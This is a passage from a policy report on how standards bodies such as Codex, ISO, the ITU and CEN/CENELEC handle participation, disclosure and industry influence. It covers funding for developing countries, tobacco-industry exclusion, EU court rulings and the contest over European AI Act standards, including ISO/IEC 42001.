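The second fund did not last until 2027. By September 2025 it had too little money to start new projects and had paused several others (Food Safety News, *WHO reveals hit to funding for scientific advice*, 2025). Just before the Commission met that November, its Executive Committee acknowledged that the fund was being phased out and recommended asking members how eligible countries could now get support (FAO, *The Executive Committee sets the stage for the Commission*).

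The Trust Fund has no obvious replacement. The Standards and Trade Development Facility (STDF), a partnership based at the WTO, helps developing countries meet international rules on food safety and on animal and plant health. But at the STDF's November 2025 meeting, FAO warned that the facility could not replace the Trust Fund, which was designed to strengthen national Codex institutions. The STDF was also short of money. Donors had pledged $2.7 million towards a 2026 work plan costing $7.1 million (STDF, 2026).

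In July 2026 FAO announced an extra $500,000 over two years for the Codex Secretariat to spend on committees, publishing and digital systems. It also promised to help developing countries build the capacity to implement Codex standards, which does not necessarily give them more say in what the standards contain.

The shortage also affects the scientific panels. JECFA, the panel that evaluates additives, contaminants and veterinary drugs, cut its October 2025 meeting to a single subject, arsenic, and postponed an evaluation of dioxins. Countries that have learned to collect data may therefore wait longer for the panels to assess it.

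The closure creates a chance to learn what the first evaluation could not show. Researchers could follow the 62 countries for several years and count the meetings they attend, the comments they submit and the proposals they make. The best comparison would be with eligible countries that never had a project, though governments that applied were probably more interested in Codex from the start.

### Shared posts at ISO and regional groups at the ITU

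ISO pays for some experts from developing countries to attend committee meetings. It organises its wider training and support through Action Plans for developing countries, the latest of which covers 2026 to 2030. It also encourages twinning, in which the national body of a richer country works with one from a developing country. The two may lead a committee or working group together, as Brazil and Sweden did for the standard on social responsibility. The more experienced body may also help the other prepare its comments and votes.

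Twinning goes further than paying for travel because it can put someone from a poorer country in charge of a draft or a timetable. But the richer partner usually knows the subject and the people better, and it can choose a committee where it wants an ally. The results so far look modest, since developing countries other than China still hold few of ISO's leadership posts. To judge twinning itself, ISO would need to check whether the junior partners kept their posts, or won others, after the arrangement ended.

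The ITU offers delegates from eligible countries fellowships that cover some or all of the cost of attending its meetings. Several of its study groups, the committees that write telecommunication standards, also have regional groups, including some for Africa. Governments in a region can use these to agree on a joint proposal before the full study group meets. Ten countries with one engineer each can together follow ten subjects if each engineer takes one and reports to the rest.

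Regional cooperation addresses the lack of expertise at home better than a fellowship alone. In the cardamom project, three neighbouring countries developed one proposal together. ISO's procedures give less scope for regional proposals because national bodies comment and vote individually.

When countries in a region take a joint position, a large country may dominate its neighbours, and a company that persuades one regional meeting may gain the support of a dozen governments. A regional group therefore needs members who can check proposals independently, and many groups lack such members.

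### Meeting online

Codex and ISO moved most of their meetings online in 2020, when the pandemic stopped travel, and both have since kept some remote work. Online meetings removed the cost that the first Trust Fund was created to pay. In July 2026 Sarah Cahill, the Commission's secretary, said Codex had managed to "broaden participation through new working modalities" (FAO's *The Codex family meets to adopt new texts, reflect, and look ahead*).

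Broader participation may not narrow the gap between rich and poor countries. Online attendance is cheaper for companies and rich governments too, and they have more staff who can join. If a poor country goes from no delegates to two while a rich one goes from five to fifteen, the gap between them grows from five to thirteen. It would be useful to know how many poorer countries attended, spoke and submitted comments before and after the change.

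Time zones put some delegations at a disadvantage whatever the hour. In November, a session that starts at 1 p.m. in Geneva starts at 6 a.m. in Costa Rica and at midnight in Fiji. A poor connection can do more harm, because a delegate whose line has dropped when the chair asks for objections looks the same as one who agrees, and the committee may record consensus.

Delegates who join online also miss the conversations in corridors and over coffee where they can test a compromise without committing their government. Those with colleagues in other capitals can phone them, but a newcomer may not know whom to call. Perhaps for this reason, people who can travel often still do. Participants at the STDF's November 2025 meeting in Geneva could join online, but most came in person.

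Electronic working groups, like the one Bhutan led, avoid some of these problems because members comment in writing over several weeks.

### Presence without expertise

Critics of paid attendance argue that a delegate without expert support changes nothing. FAO and WHO largely accepted this argument when they redesigned the fund. It is weaker where a country's only delegate would otherwise come from a food company, as sometimes happened at the nutrition committee. Paying for a health official to attend could change the position the country takes there, even if the official is inexperienced.

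First visits can also be worth paying for because they show officials what they need to prepare. This justifies one or two trips followed by help at home, but not travel year after year for a country that never submits a comment.

### Donors with products to sell

A country may also hesitate to oppose the government that pays for its training. South Korea hosted Trust Fund trainees from five African countries in December 2024. According to FAO's *Republic of Korea hosts training and inspires action in beneficiary countries*, the programme included a session on how Codex develops standards for traditional Korean food. South Korea is a leading exporter of laver, an edible seaweed, and in November 2025 the Codex Executive Committee agreed to a proposal to turn an Asian regional standard for laver into a worldwide one.

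This shows an opportunity for influence, as does India's part in the cardamom project. Showing that either donor used it would require further evidence, such as trainees' governments supporting that donor's proposals more often after the training than before. That is hard to check because Codex's meeting reports do not attribute statements and it uses secret ballots.

A common fund gives recipients some protection from donor influence, since they do not owe their place to a single donor. That protection weakens when donors deliver the training themselves, or when the fund is too short of money to refuse an offer.

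Companies may fill part of the gap as government aid shrinks. At a 2025 meeting, several STDF members recommended finding better ways to use private-sector contributions. The meeting also approved a grant to prepare a project on a standard for food-safe jute sacks for cocoa. SSAFE, a food-industry association, said its members were willing to support the work, and several participants thought Codex could later take up the standard, according to STDF. Chocolate makers know a good deal about contamination and have reason to want clean sacks. They also have an interest in how much of the cost falls on sack makers and cocoa farmers, many of whom are in the countries the grant is meant to help.

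## Disclosure, exclusion and outside review

Reserved seats and travel grants are meant to change a committee by bringing more people into it. A standards body can also publish the names of current participants, exclude some of them, or let an outsider review what they have written. These measures can work even where no consumer group or poor country has an expert available to take part.

### Who was in the room

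Codex prints a list of participants at the back of each meeting report, usually with each person's ministry or employer. CEN and CENELEC keep their lists private, as the European Commission said in a reply to the European Ombudsman, who was looking into standards for artificial intelligence.

| What an outsider can find | Codex | CEN and CENELEC |
|---|---|---|
| Names of participants | In the published meeting report | On a closed online platform |
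| Employers | Usually next to the name | Not on the platform, which gives only the national body that appointed the expert |
| Drafts and comments | Mostly online | Closed, apart from the draft that goes to public enquiry |
| Who said what | Usually left out of the report | A code of conduct restricts naming |

The European code of conduct asks participants not to reveal one another's identity or affiliation without consent when they use information that is not in the official minutes. This protects frank discussion, since an engineer may admit a product's weakness more readily if the remark will not appear in the press. Protecting frank discussion is a much stronger reason to hide who made a remark than to hide who attended, and Codex separates the two.

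The Codex participant lists made the studies of its nutrition and labelling committees possible and let outsiders check campaigners' figures. In 2017 the British campaign group Baby Milk Action put industry's share of Codex nutrition meetings at 40% in *To be trustworthy Codex standards should be protected from commercial influence*. Silva and colleagues later counted 42% across 11 meetings. Campaigners and the Commission disagree about whether industry dominates the European committee for AI standards, and there is no public list of employers to settle the question.

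A public list of delegates can still omit important details, such as who employed 11 Vietnamese delegates in 2019. A consultant's entry may name a one-person firm but not the client paying for the trip, so the campaigners who complained to the Ombudsman also wanted consultants to disclose their clients.

Codex published its lists of delegates throughout the years that Silva and colleagues studied, but governments still filled their delegations with company staff. A list changes behaviour only if someone in the country reads it and objects, and the ministry cares about the objection. Researchers could test this by comparing countries where the press reported on the delegation with countries where it did not.

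IBFAN, the network to which Baby Milk Action belongs, also wants Codex to distinguish business associations from public-interest groups among its observers. Baby Milk Action complained that nearly all the other speakers at a 2017 Codex event for non-governmental organisations represented corporate interests or took corporate money. Of the organisations represented, the World Sugar Research Organisation and the Grocery Manufacturers Association are easy to classify. The Association of American Feed Control Officials, whose members are regulators, and AOAC International, a scientific association that publishes laboratory methods, are harder. To classify such groups, Codex would need a rule about funding, and observers would have to publish their accounts.

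According to *Αναθεώρηση του Κανονισμού Τυποποίησης 1025/2012* (2026), from the Greek open-technology organisation ΕΛ/ΛΑΚ, the regulation that the European Commission proposed in October would require standards bodies to publish a list of all the stakeholders who take part in developing each standard. If the list gives only the national body that appointed each participant, it will add little to what the closed platform already shows.

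Outsiders need to see the comments and the committee's replies, as well as participants' names, to trace influence. ISO and CEN committees already use a standard table to record each national body's comment, the change it wants and the committee's response. Publishing these tables once a standard is final would let researchers follow a clause from proposal to adoption, although the entries name the country and not the company that may have written the comment.

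### Conflict rules for experts but not delegates

FAO and WHO apply stricter rules to the scientific panels that advise Codex. Panel members serve as individuals. Before a meeting, they declare paid work, research money, investments and patents that bear on the subject. For jobs and research funding, the declaration goes back four years. WHO also asks every expert about money from tobacco companies, whatever the meeting is about. Officials can then exclude an expert, or let them contribute information but take no part in the conclusions.

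The rules leave room for judgement. In 2006 WHO barred the International Life Sciences Institute (ILSI), a scientific body funded largely by food and chemical companies, from its work on food and water standards, but it did not bar individuals connected with ILSI. Ten years later, the chair and co-chair of an FAO/WHO meeting on the weedkiller glyphosate both held positions in ILSI's organisations, one of which had received large donations from Monsanto, the main manufacturer, and from a pesticide trade association. The meeting concluded that glyphosate residues in food were unlikely to cause cancer. European and American regulators came to similar conclusions, so the ties do not show that different experts would have decided otherwise, but they gave critics an easy reason to dismiss the result.

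A declaration also covers only the expert. It does nothing about the panel's dependence on studies that manufacturers pay for.

National delegations have no equivalent rule. A toxicologist who advises on the safe intake of a drug must declare a consultancy with its manufacturer, but when Codex later debates the limit, an employee of the same manufacturer may sit in a government's delegation and declare only a job title. FAO and WHO have little power over whom governments send, but governments could agree on a common rule for themselves, as they have for tobacco.

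The European Commission has rejected a conflict-of-interest rule for European standards committees. Members of its own expert groups, which help it prepare laws, must declare that they have no conflict of interest. The Commission argues that applying this requirement to standards work would exclude the companies that make AI systems and lose the expertise the committee needs.

That is a fair objection to exclusion but not to disclosure. Under the Commission's rules for expert groups, the ban on conflicts applies to people appointed in a personal capacity. Companies and trade associations may join as representatives of an interest if they enter the EU's lobbying register. Standards bodies could adopt the same registration requirement without losing engineers. The Commission adds that it would have to assess how publishing the standards groups' membership or documents would affect CEN and CENELEC's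 business model. They earn money from their texts, but publishing a list of members' employers would not reduce that income.

### Keeping the tobacco companies out

The WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control, in force since 2005, goes furthest towards excluding industry. Article 5.3 requires governments to protect their tobacco-control policies from the "commercial and other vested interests of the tobacco industry", in accordance with national law. In 2008 the treaty's members adopted guidelines based on the premise that the industry's interests and public health are in irreconcilable conflict.

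The guidelines advise governments to deal with the companies only when regulation strictly requires it, and to do so in public where possible. They also advise governments to refuse partnerships and voluntary agreements with the industry, and to keep its employees off bodies that set health policy and off national delegations to the treaty's meetings.

A 2017 Reuters investigation based on internal Philip Morris documents showed that the company wanted more delegates at those meetings from outside health ministries. An official from a trade or agriculture ministry does not break the guidelines by attending, even if a company lobbied for them to be included. China's state tobacco monopoly is also a government agency and has sent officials to the meetings. The guidelines say governments should treat a state-owned tobacco company like any other, but they are not binding.

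Excluding the industry worked better in developing test methods. WHO set up its Tobacco Laboratory Network (TobLabNet) in 2005 with government, university and other laboratories independent of the industry. In 2008 the treaty's members asked WHO to validate methods for measuring substances in cigarettes and their smoke. To check whether a method is reliable, laboratories in the network test the same cigarettes with the same written procedure and look at the spread of their results. In 2012 TobLabNet published its procedure for intense smoking, in which the ventilation holes are blocked, six years before ISO published a similar one.

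Excluding the companies therefore did not delay this method, although Canada had already worked out the puffing regime. Methods for other substances took longer, and the set requested in 2008 took about a decade. Public laboratories had to find the staff and machines that companies would have supplied to an ISO committee for free. The larger disadvantage was legal, because EU law still specified the ISO methods and the Dutch foundation could not make the regulator use WHO's.

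The network gave governments a source of expertise independent of the companies. One member, the Dutch institute RIVM, ran the tests that exposed the gap between declared and intense readings. This is good evidence that excluding companies can produce a sound alternative text, but only weak evidence that it can change the rules companies must follow.

Cigarettes are a favourable case for independent testing because anyone can buy them, their chemistry is well known, and a public laboratory can measure the smoke without information from the manufacturer. TobLabNet also built on earlier work in which the industry had a large part. Its procedure for intense smoking refers to ISO standards for the smoking machine and for storing cigarettes before a test.

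A regulator that excluded pesticide companies would have to commission years of animal studies itself or decide without those studies. Where only the company has the data, it is more practical to require the company to supply the data and answer questions on the record, while others write the draft and make the decision. The Article 5.3 guidelines already allow that kind of contact. The premise of irreconcilable conflict is also harder to defend outside tobacco, because people need food and medicines, and a well-made standard can serve both the maker and the user.

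### Two rulings on European standards

European courts began to look more closely at standards because of a dispute over a youth centre in Dublin. James Elliott Construction had built it on crushed stone from Irish Asphalt. Pyrite made the stone swell and the building crack, and the builder sued the supplier. The contract required stone that met the Irish version of a European harmonised standard, so Ireland's Supreme Court asked the EU's Court of Justice whether the EU court had the power to interpret that standard.

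In October 2016 the Court ruled that it did. The harmonised standard was part of EU law because, although a private body had written it, the Commission had requested and supervised the work, and publication of the reference in the Official Journal had given it legal effects. The Court also held that the Commission must subject the work of the standards bodies to "detailed monitoring".

The European Commission says it improved its procedures after the ruling, with a new template for its requests, guidance for the officials who check standards, and a handbook on European standardisation. But the handbook it cites dates from 2015, a year before the ruling. Seven Commission officials are registered as observers on AI standards. They attend meetings and comment on drafts but do not write them.

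In the second case, two non-profit organisations, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, had asked the Commission for copies of harmonised standards, mostly on toy safety. The Commission refused because the texts were under copyright, and a lower court agreed. In March 2024 the Court of Justice overturned that decision, finding an overriding public interest in disclosing standards that form part of EU law.

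The Court's ruling did not change copyright itself. According to Fortuna's *Court ruling casts doubt on bloc's standards bodies' funding*, CEN and CENELEC stressed that a right to read a document does not include a right to copy or resell it. The applicants' lawyers predicted a "full reset" of the system, because national bodies could no longer charge large sums for texts the Commission had to provide for free. Olia Kanevskaia, an academic at Utrecht University, thought the ruling was likely to affect how CEN and CENELEC fund their work. In its October 2026 proposal, the Commission accepted the principle and planned public repositories for such standards, EUbusiness reported.

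Neither ruling gave the public access to the drafting process. The European Commission argues that a harmonised standard becomes part of EU law only when its reference appears in the Official Journal, so the public interest that the Court recognised does not extend to drafts, minutes or experts' contributions. It adds that it must withhold these papers to protect the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC unless another public interest overrides them. On this view, the public can read a standard once it has legal effect but cannot see which objections the committee rejected during drafting. Days after the judgment, Michael Veale of University College London complained to Fortuna that standards touching on fundamental rights were still being written in private by a narrow set of experts.

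The European Ombudsman has asked the Commission to be more open about how EU standards for AI are developed, but has not gone as far as the campaigners wanted (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

### The power to refuse

The Commission's strongest power over a standards body is that it can decline to publish a reference to its standard. Without that reference, following the standard gives no presumption of conformity.

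The Commission will assess AI standards against a checklist agreed with CEN and CENELEC. A standard should be consistent with the law, leave no room for arbitrary choices, and contain reproducible tests. In February 2025, officials applied the checklist to all the AI drafts and found problems, including with the level of detail in the technical requirements. The Commission also considered whether an existing standard, ISO/IEC 42001, could serve for the quality management that the EU's AI Act requires, but rejected it because its concept of risk differed too much from the Act's.

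After publication, a member state or the European Parliament can lodge a formal objection. Germany did so over a standard for diggers and other earth-moving machines. In 2015 the Commission decided that following the standard's clause on the driver's field of view would no longer give manufacturers a presumption of conformity, because the clause fell short of the machinery law. The clause relied on an ISO test, and ISO published a revised version of that test in 2017. The objection probably contributed, though ISO reviews its standards regularly and might have revised this one anyway.

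Refusal works best when the law is specific. The European Commission says it may not interfere in a standard's technical content if the standard follows proper procedure and matches the law's essential requirements. If a law requires "appropriate" accuracy and a committee of manufacturers settles on 90% when 95% was feasible, an official checking the standard against the law may find nothing wrong. The law has to set the public-interest benchmark that Carpenter and Moss ask for, and a vague law barely sets one.

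Refusing a standard also leaves firms without one, which is hardest on small firms, so the Commission comes under pressure to accept an imperfect standard.

EU lawmakers have changed who makes decisions inside the European standards bodies. EUbusiness' *EU agrees upgrade for European standardisation system* (2022) reported the political agreement that became Regulation 2022/2480. Since July 2023, only representatives of national standards bodies may accept or refuse a Commission request, approve the work it calls for, or adopt, revise or withdraw the resulting standards.

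The amendment was aimed mainly at ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body, where companies are members themselves and larger ones have more votes. At CEN and CENELEC, national bodies already cast the final votes. The amendment ended companies' direct vote on the standards with the most legal weight, but company engineers still write drafts at ETSI and sit on the national committees that decide how a country votes. Comparing ETSI's decisions before and after 2023 would show whether any outcome changed.

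### Common specifications and the twin track

If no suitable harmonised standard exists, some EU laws let the Commission adopt "common specifications", technical requirements that carry the same presumption of conformity. The EU has had common technical specifications for HIV and hepatitis blood tests since 2002.

The AI Act allows the Commission to adopt common specifications if the standards bodies refuse a request, miss the deadline, depart from the request or do not adequately address fundamental rights. A company that does not follow these specifications must show that its own solution is at least equivalent. The Commission told the Ombudsman that it had no plans to use this power for AI but would reconsider if the finished standards proved unsatisfactory.

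Karen Yeung, a law professor, and Patricia Shaw, a consultant, both involved in the AI standards work, would have the European Commission make much more use of its power to issue common specifications. In 2025 they proposed a "twin track", described in the University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn*. Standards bodies would keep the first track, for standards that mainly make products work together or set minimum levels of health and safety. The second track would be for standards that affect many groups in varied settings, especially where those groups' interests conflict directly with the provider's or the need to protect them is politically contested. On this track, the Commission would preside over the drafting and issue common specifications after a more open process.

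Yeung and Shaw argue that engineers can settle whether two plugs fit, but have no special authority over how far a product may intrude on privacy. The same distinction between questions of fact and questions of acceptable risk limits the case for company experts. But the two tracks overlap. The cigarette test belongs on the first track because it concerns health protection, and on the second because smokers' interests conflict with those of the companies. A rule that sent all health and safety work to the standards bodies would therefore miss the standard with the strongest evidence of capture. Yeung and Shaw accept that someone still has to work out the criteria and procedures.

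CEN and CENELEC (2025) argue that specifications written outside the recognised system can be less transparent and less practical because they are less likely to reflect the views of independent experts from all sides. They want the Commission to use such specifications only in exceptional cases and under defined conditions. Both organisations keep their own working papers closed, which weakens their argument about transparency. However, they submit every draft standard to public comment and then to a vote of national bodies, and a drafting process run by the Commission would need comparable steps.

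The Swedish trade agency, Kommerskollegium, has less at stake but makes a similar argument. In *Common Specifications*, it also prefers harmonised standards as the main route and asks for clearer safeguards on openness and inclusion when the Commission prepares its own texts. It warns that the copyright question remains unresolved, and it objects to extending common specifications to more product laws before the wider reform because that could create fragmentation and uncertainty. ΕΛ/ΛΑΚ, which broadly supports the reform, notes that the two bills contain different procedures for common specifications.

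If the Commission took over the drafting, companies would lobby its officials instead of sitting beside the convenor, and the officials would still need the companies' data. As with the banks at the Basel Committee, this might weaken companies' control without removing it. Officials also have their own aims, such as protecting European manufacturers or meeting a deadline. Hennessy and Mügge (2026), in *European standardization in flux*, conclude that the Commission already has robust ways to intervene in standard setting, but that using them could damage the whole system's legitimacy.

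The Commission has so far chosen the narrower course. Its October 2026 proposal keeps harmonised standards as the normal route, even where rights are at stake, and treats common specifications as what EUbusiness calls a "targeted fallback measure". KAN, the German body that represents occupational safety interests in standardisation, says in *Standardisation in the context of European policy objectives* that common specifications have nevertheless become much more important.

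## Who writes AI standards at ISO and in Europe

The draft AI standards that the European Commission checked in February 2025 came from Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21), which CEN and CENELEC set up in June 2021. JTC 21 writes the harmonised standards for the EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024. JTC 21 takes much of its material from an older international committee, Subcommittee 42 (SC 42) of ISO and IEC's joint committee on information technology. A company that wants to shape the European rules can therefore start by influencing the international text.

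Most of the Act concerns "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, marks exams or helps run a power grid. Their providers must manage risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, use suitable data and allow for human oversight. Providers of most such systems assess their own compliance, so a company can follow a cited standard, declare that its product meets the law and sell it without an outside check. The researchers Mélanie Gornet and Winston Maxwell have observed that no earlier EU law had used harmonised standards to attest compliance with fundamental rights. Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, cites their observation in *Bias baked in* (January 2025).

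### The two committees

ISO and IEC created SC 42 in 2017, and the American National Standards Institute runs its secretariat. SC 42's published standards include ISO/IEC 22989 on terminology (2022), ISO/IEC 23894 on risk management (2023), ISO/IEC 42001 on AI management systems (2023) and ISO/IEC 42005 on assessing an AI system's effects on people and society (2025).

Corporate Europe Observatory found that a vice-president of Huawei's research arm chaired the committee in January 2025. The convenors of its working groups included employees of Huawei, Fujitsu and NVIDIA, as well as a consultant who had spent 17 years at Microsoft. These posts give their holders an opportunity to influence the committee's work.

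Corporate Europe Observatory had no count of SC 42's members, so for the international level it used the 2004 survey of ISO's environmental committee, which is old and concerns another subject. The World Bank reports that 69% of ISO committee members in information technology come from industry, which is a better guide. People active in both AI committees told Corporate Europe Observatory that JTC 21 is more diverse than SC 42.

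JTC 21 has five working groups, and the Danish standards body runs its secretariat. Sebastian Hallensleben, who chaired it in January 2025, published a "dashboard" of several dozen projects in progress, which standards committees rarely do. The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC in May 2023 for standards on ten subjects, including risk management, transparency, human oversight and cybersecurity. It amended the request in 2025 to fit the final Act. The Commission left out ETSI, the telecommunications standards body, reportedly because it thought American and Chinese companies had become dominant there.

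The European Commission originally wanted the AI standards in 2025, but it had not yet cited any in the Official Journal when it wrote to the Ombudsman in February 2026. It said it was concerned by the delay and might issue guidance to fill the gap.

### Counting the members of JTC 21

There is no public list of JTC 21's members, so Corporate Europe Observatory searched LinkedIn for variations of the committee's name. It also included people identified as participants in other members' posts or in conference biographies, and found 143 people in all.

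| Group | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Academia and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Everyone else | 29 | 20% |

Corporate Europe Observatory emphasises that companies and consultancies together make up 55%. As a campaign group, it had reason to want a high number, but it published its method, and several of its sources said the list seemed accurate.

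The list is incomplete. The European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) put the number of registered experts at more than 200. If there were exactly 200, the search missed 57 people. The share from companies and consultancies could be as low as 39%, if none of the 57 worked for either, or as high as 68%, if all of them did.

Industry's share could be inflated, because a consultant who sells advice on the AI Act has more to gain from advertising a committee seat online than a civil servant does. Corporate Europe Observatory, however, sees no reason to expect a bias in who mentions the committee online.

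The count gives less support to the group's claim that large technology companies dominate. More than half of the company representatives worked for European firms, in fields from medical devices to telecommunications. Nearly a quarter worked for American companies and four worked for Huawei, together about 17 people, or 12% of the 143. These companies did send larger teams than most. Microsoft and IBM each sent four current employees, while most European firms sent one. The claim of dominance therefore rests mainly on interviews with participants.

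The European Commission has given two different accounts of the committee's membership. In January 2025 it acknowledged that industry "still represents the majority of participants" and called this a functional feature of technical work. A year later, it told the Ombudsman that civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts. The second account relied on a questionnaire that the committee's inclusiveness group sent out in March 2025.

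Both accounts could be right if many consultants described themselves as independent, since a consultant whom a company pays to attend may count as industry in one survey and as independent in the other. In Corporate Europe Observatory's list, companies other than consultancies have only 38%, which leaves 62% for everyone else. The people who answered the questionnaire may also differ from those who did not. Outsiders cannot check either possibility because the results are on CEN and CENELEC's closed online platform.

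### The inclusiveness group and the funded organisations

The inclusiveness group began in January 2023 on a proposal from SBS, which represents small firms, and ETUC, the trade union confederation. An ETUC representative chairs it, and a representative of ANEC, the consumer organisation, recently became co-chair. The group meets monthly with a few industry representatives and Commission officials. It reviews a public newsletter, ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), which covers both AI committees and has about 500 subscribers. After the questionnaire, the group proposed ways to improve participation, but these proposals are also on the closed platform.

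The group can recruit and inform people, but it cannot vote on standards. Some of the organisations behind it have a stronger position in the drafting. SBS convenes the working group responsible for risk management, quality management and conformity assessment, three of the most important subjects for companies that must comply with the Act. ANEC has experts in every working group. Three other non-profit organisations, 5Rights, Equinet and Algorithm Audit, are also active in the drafting.

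The SBS convenorship is some evidence against the view that large companies run the committee, although small firms may also want cheap compliance. The civil society experts told Corporate Europe Observatory that they were making a positive difference on human rights. Confirming this would require the same evidence from drafts and comments as confirming Microsoft's influence. One participant from a non-profit said it had taken nine months just to get access to the documents.

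### National committees and employees of the same company

National standards bodies vote on JTC 21's drafts, so the committees that instruct them matter as much as the experts who write the drafts. Three countries publish the members of their AI committees. Corporate Europe Observatory compiled the figures below from those lists.

| Country | Industry | Academia and research | Civil society |
|---|---|---|---|
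| France | More than half | 18% | 4% |
| Britain (89 members) | More than half | About 20% | 2 people |
| Netherlands (52 members) | 30 people, or 58% | Not given | Fewer organisations than Philips has branches on the committee |

These figures are more reliable than the count of JTC 21 because they do not depend on who uses LinkedIn. Britain still votes on European standards despite having left the EU. All three committees have an industry majority. The French committee has multiple participants from Microsoft, Amazon, Huawei and IBM.

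A membership list may still reveal little about who does the work. An officer on one national AI committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that about 20 people followed the subject and at most five wrote the standards. Large companies can pay someone to do that writing.

Several people described how employees of one company support each other across national delegations. An anonymous expert saw people from seven countries raise their hands and express similar views, then realised that "they all have the same line manager". Camille Dornier, who followed the committee for the European consumer organisation BEUC, saw an expert defend a comment by an expert from another country who worked for the same company. Participants in meetings hear only each speaker's name and country, so a convenor who counts seven countries in agreement may record broad support for what is really one company's position.

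Microsoft employees regularly headed at least three national delegations, including Ireland's. Heads of delegation must present their national committee's agreed position, but they choose the emphasis and can decide when to ask a question. Ireland's standards body held JTC 21's February 2024 plenary in Microsoft's Dublin office, and Amazon sponsored the November plenary in Turin. The European Commission answered that national bodies take turns hosting and choose the venue, and that a university had hosted the meeting after Dublin. Nobody has traced a change in a draft to either venue.

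### The dispute over ISO/IEC 42001

The best-documented dispute in JTC 21 was over ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI that some participants wanted Europe to adopt. It sets requirements for how organisations assign responsibility, assess risks and check their own performance, and outside firms can certify companies to it. Article 17 of the AI Act also requires providers of high-risk systems to run a quality management system, so using the existing standard would have saved years of drafting and spared companies a second system.

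CEN's agreement with ISO gives international standards priority, provided they meet European legal and market requirements. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, CEN adopted 35% of its standards directly from ISO, and CENELEC adopted 81% of its standards directly from IEC.

An anonymous expert active in both AI committees told Corporate Europe Observatory that American participants, particularly large technology companies, pressed hard for ISO/IEC 42001. No company document or named participant confirms who was behind the campaign. Corporate Europe Observatory also reports that a Microsoft employee edited the standard at SC 42 and then served as JTC 21's editor on the same subject.

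ISO/IEC 42001 defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty". The effect can be good or bad, and the organisation judges it against its own objectives. The AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, and the relevant harm is to people's health, safety or fundamental rights.

Suppose a firm sells software that sorts job applications. Extra testing would prevent 30 wrongful rejections a year, but it would delay the launch and cost the firm a €1 million contract. ISO's definition of risk covers both the lost contract and the wrongful rejections, and managers may weigh one against the other. The Act's definition excludes the lost contract. ISO/IEC 42001 calls for organisations to assess the effects of their AI on individuals and society, so a conscientious firm could still do the testing. But the firm sets its own objectives and decides how much risk it will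 accept.

Hallensleben also raised the problem that ISO/IEC 42001 deals with an organisation and its processes, while the Act regulates products. Article 17 of the Act does cover a company's procedures, but their purpose is to make each high-risk product comply with the law, whereas an organisation can use ISO/IEC 42001 to pursue whatever aims it has chosen for its AI.

The participants eventually agreed to start a European project and go through the international text line by line, keeping what fitted and changing the rest. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, the argument delayed work on quality management by more than a year. In January 2025 the Commission told the group that ISO's concept of risk concerned risk to the organisation, and it later ruled the international standard unsuitable for Article 17 of the AI Act. The replacement, prEN 18286, is a draft quality management standard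 written specifically for the Act. It went to public enquiry in October 2025, ahead of the other drafts meant to support the Act.

### A check that worked, at a cost

The law defines risk, which gives Carpenter and Moss's test of capture an unusually clear benchmark. Adopting ISO/IEC 42001 unchanged would have moved the European standard away from that benchmark. But JTC 21 did not adopt it, so the episode shows at most an attempt to influence the standard.

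The evidence of intent is also weak. SC 42 took its definition of risk from ISO's common template for management standards, including those on quality and the environment, and did not invent it to weaken European law. The expert who worked on both committees said that nobody had challenged the definition at SC 42 until JTC 21 had to apply it to a law. A European exporter that already followed ISO/IEC 42001 would also have had an honest reason to prefer one system for all its markets.

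JTC 21's experts raised the objection, and the Commission backed them. Unlike participants in SC 42, both had a legal text to cite.

The year's delay was harmful, and some interviewees suspected that large companies wanted it. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the Act's duties on high-risk systems, partly because the standards were not ready. A company that expected such a postponement could gain from a long argument. That motive does not prove that any company delayed the work on purpose, because a committee that goes through a disputed text line by line will take a long time even if everyone is sincere.

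The Act is less precise elsewhere. It requires the risk that remains after a provider has taken precautions to be "acceptable". The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, has pointed out that this word is ambiguous. Officials would find it harder to reject a draft standard that let each provider decide what was acceptable.

Standards committees also tend to specify steps for a company to follow instead of results it must achieve. Hallensleben said this makes it harder to enforce an outcome. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, who took part in standard setting for a long time, gave the example of biased data. A company could follow every step a standard prescribes for detecting bias, and its system might still discriminate.

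More than a third of the standards on JTC 21's dashboard were highly similar to ISO and IEC texts. Corporate Europe Observatory identified an editor for seven of the international standards, and six of the editors worked for companies. The expert active in both committees also said that lobbying often limited international AI standards to recommendations, because requirements cost industry money. ISO/IEC 42001 does contain requirements, so that complaint applies better to guidance such as ISO/IEC 23894.

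The Commission told Corporate Europe Observatory that some international standards might suit European law, partly because many European experts had helped to write them. To find out how much the companies' head start helped them, a researcher would have to compare each clause borrowed from those standards with the final European version.

### Faster drafting from October 2025

In October 2025 the technical boards that oversee CEN and CENELEC's committees adopted exceptional measures to speed up the AI standards. For the six most delayed drafts, a small group of already active experts would finish the text before public enquiry. A draft that passed the enquiry ballot could go straight to publication. The boards aimed to have the standards ready by the end of 2026.

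CEN and CENELEC explained in an annex to the Commission's reply that a European standard normally goes through a public enquiry and then a separate formal vote. Between the two, the committee deals with the comments and changes the text. Without the formal vote, national bodies cannot reject those changes, and the organisations representing consumers, workers, environmental interests and small firms lose their last chance to submit a formal Opinion.

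The small drafting group could also favour the companies with the largest teams, because experts who are "already active" are mostly people whose employers pay them to be. But if five people do most of the writing anyway, naming them would at least show who they are. The effect depends on who joined and on whether the full working groups had time to reconsider the small group's drafts.

The pressure for speed appears to have come from the European Commission as well as from companies. The Commission said it had urged CEN and CENELEC to act on the delay. A public authority in a hurry can weaken the procedures that protect groups with few experts, even if it does not mean to help industry. Once the standards are published, comparing each with its enquiry draft would show how much the committee changed without a vote.

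### The Ombudsman's inquiry

Corporate Europe Observatory first tried to get the names of the experts' employers through the EU's law on access to documents. In May 2025 it asked the Commission for those names and for the agendas and minutes of the working group on quality management. The Commission answered in August that it did not hold the documents. Corporate Europe Observatory could have asked the Commission to review that answer but did not.

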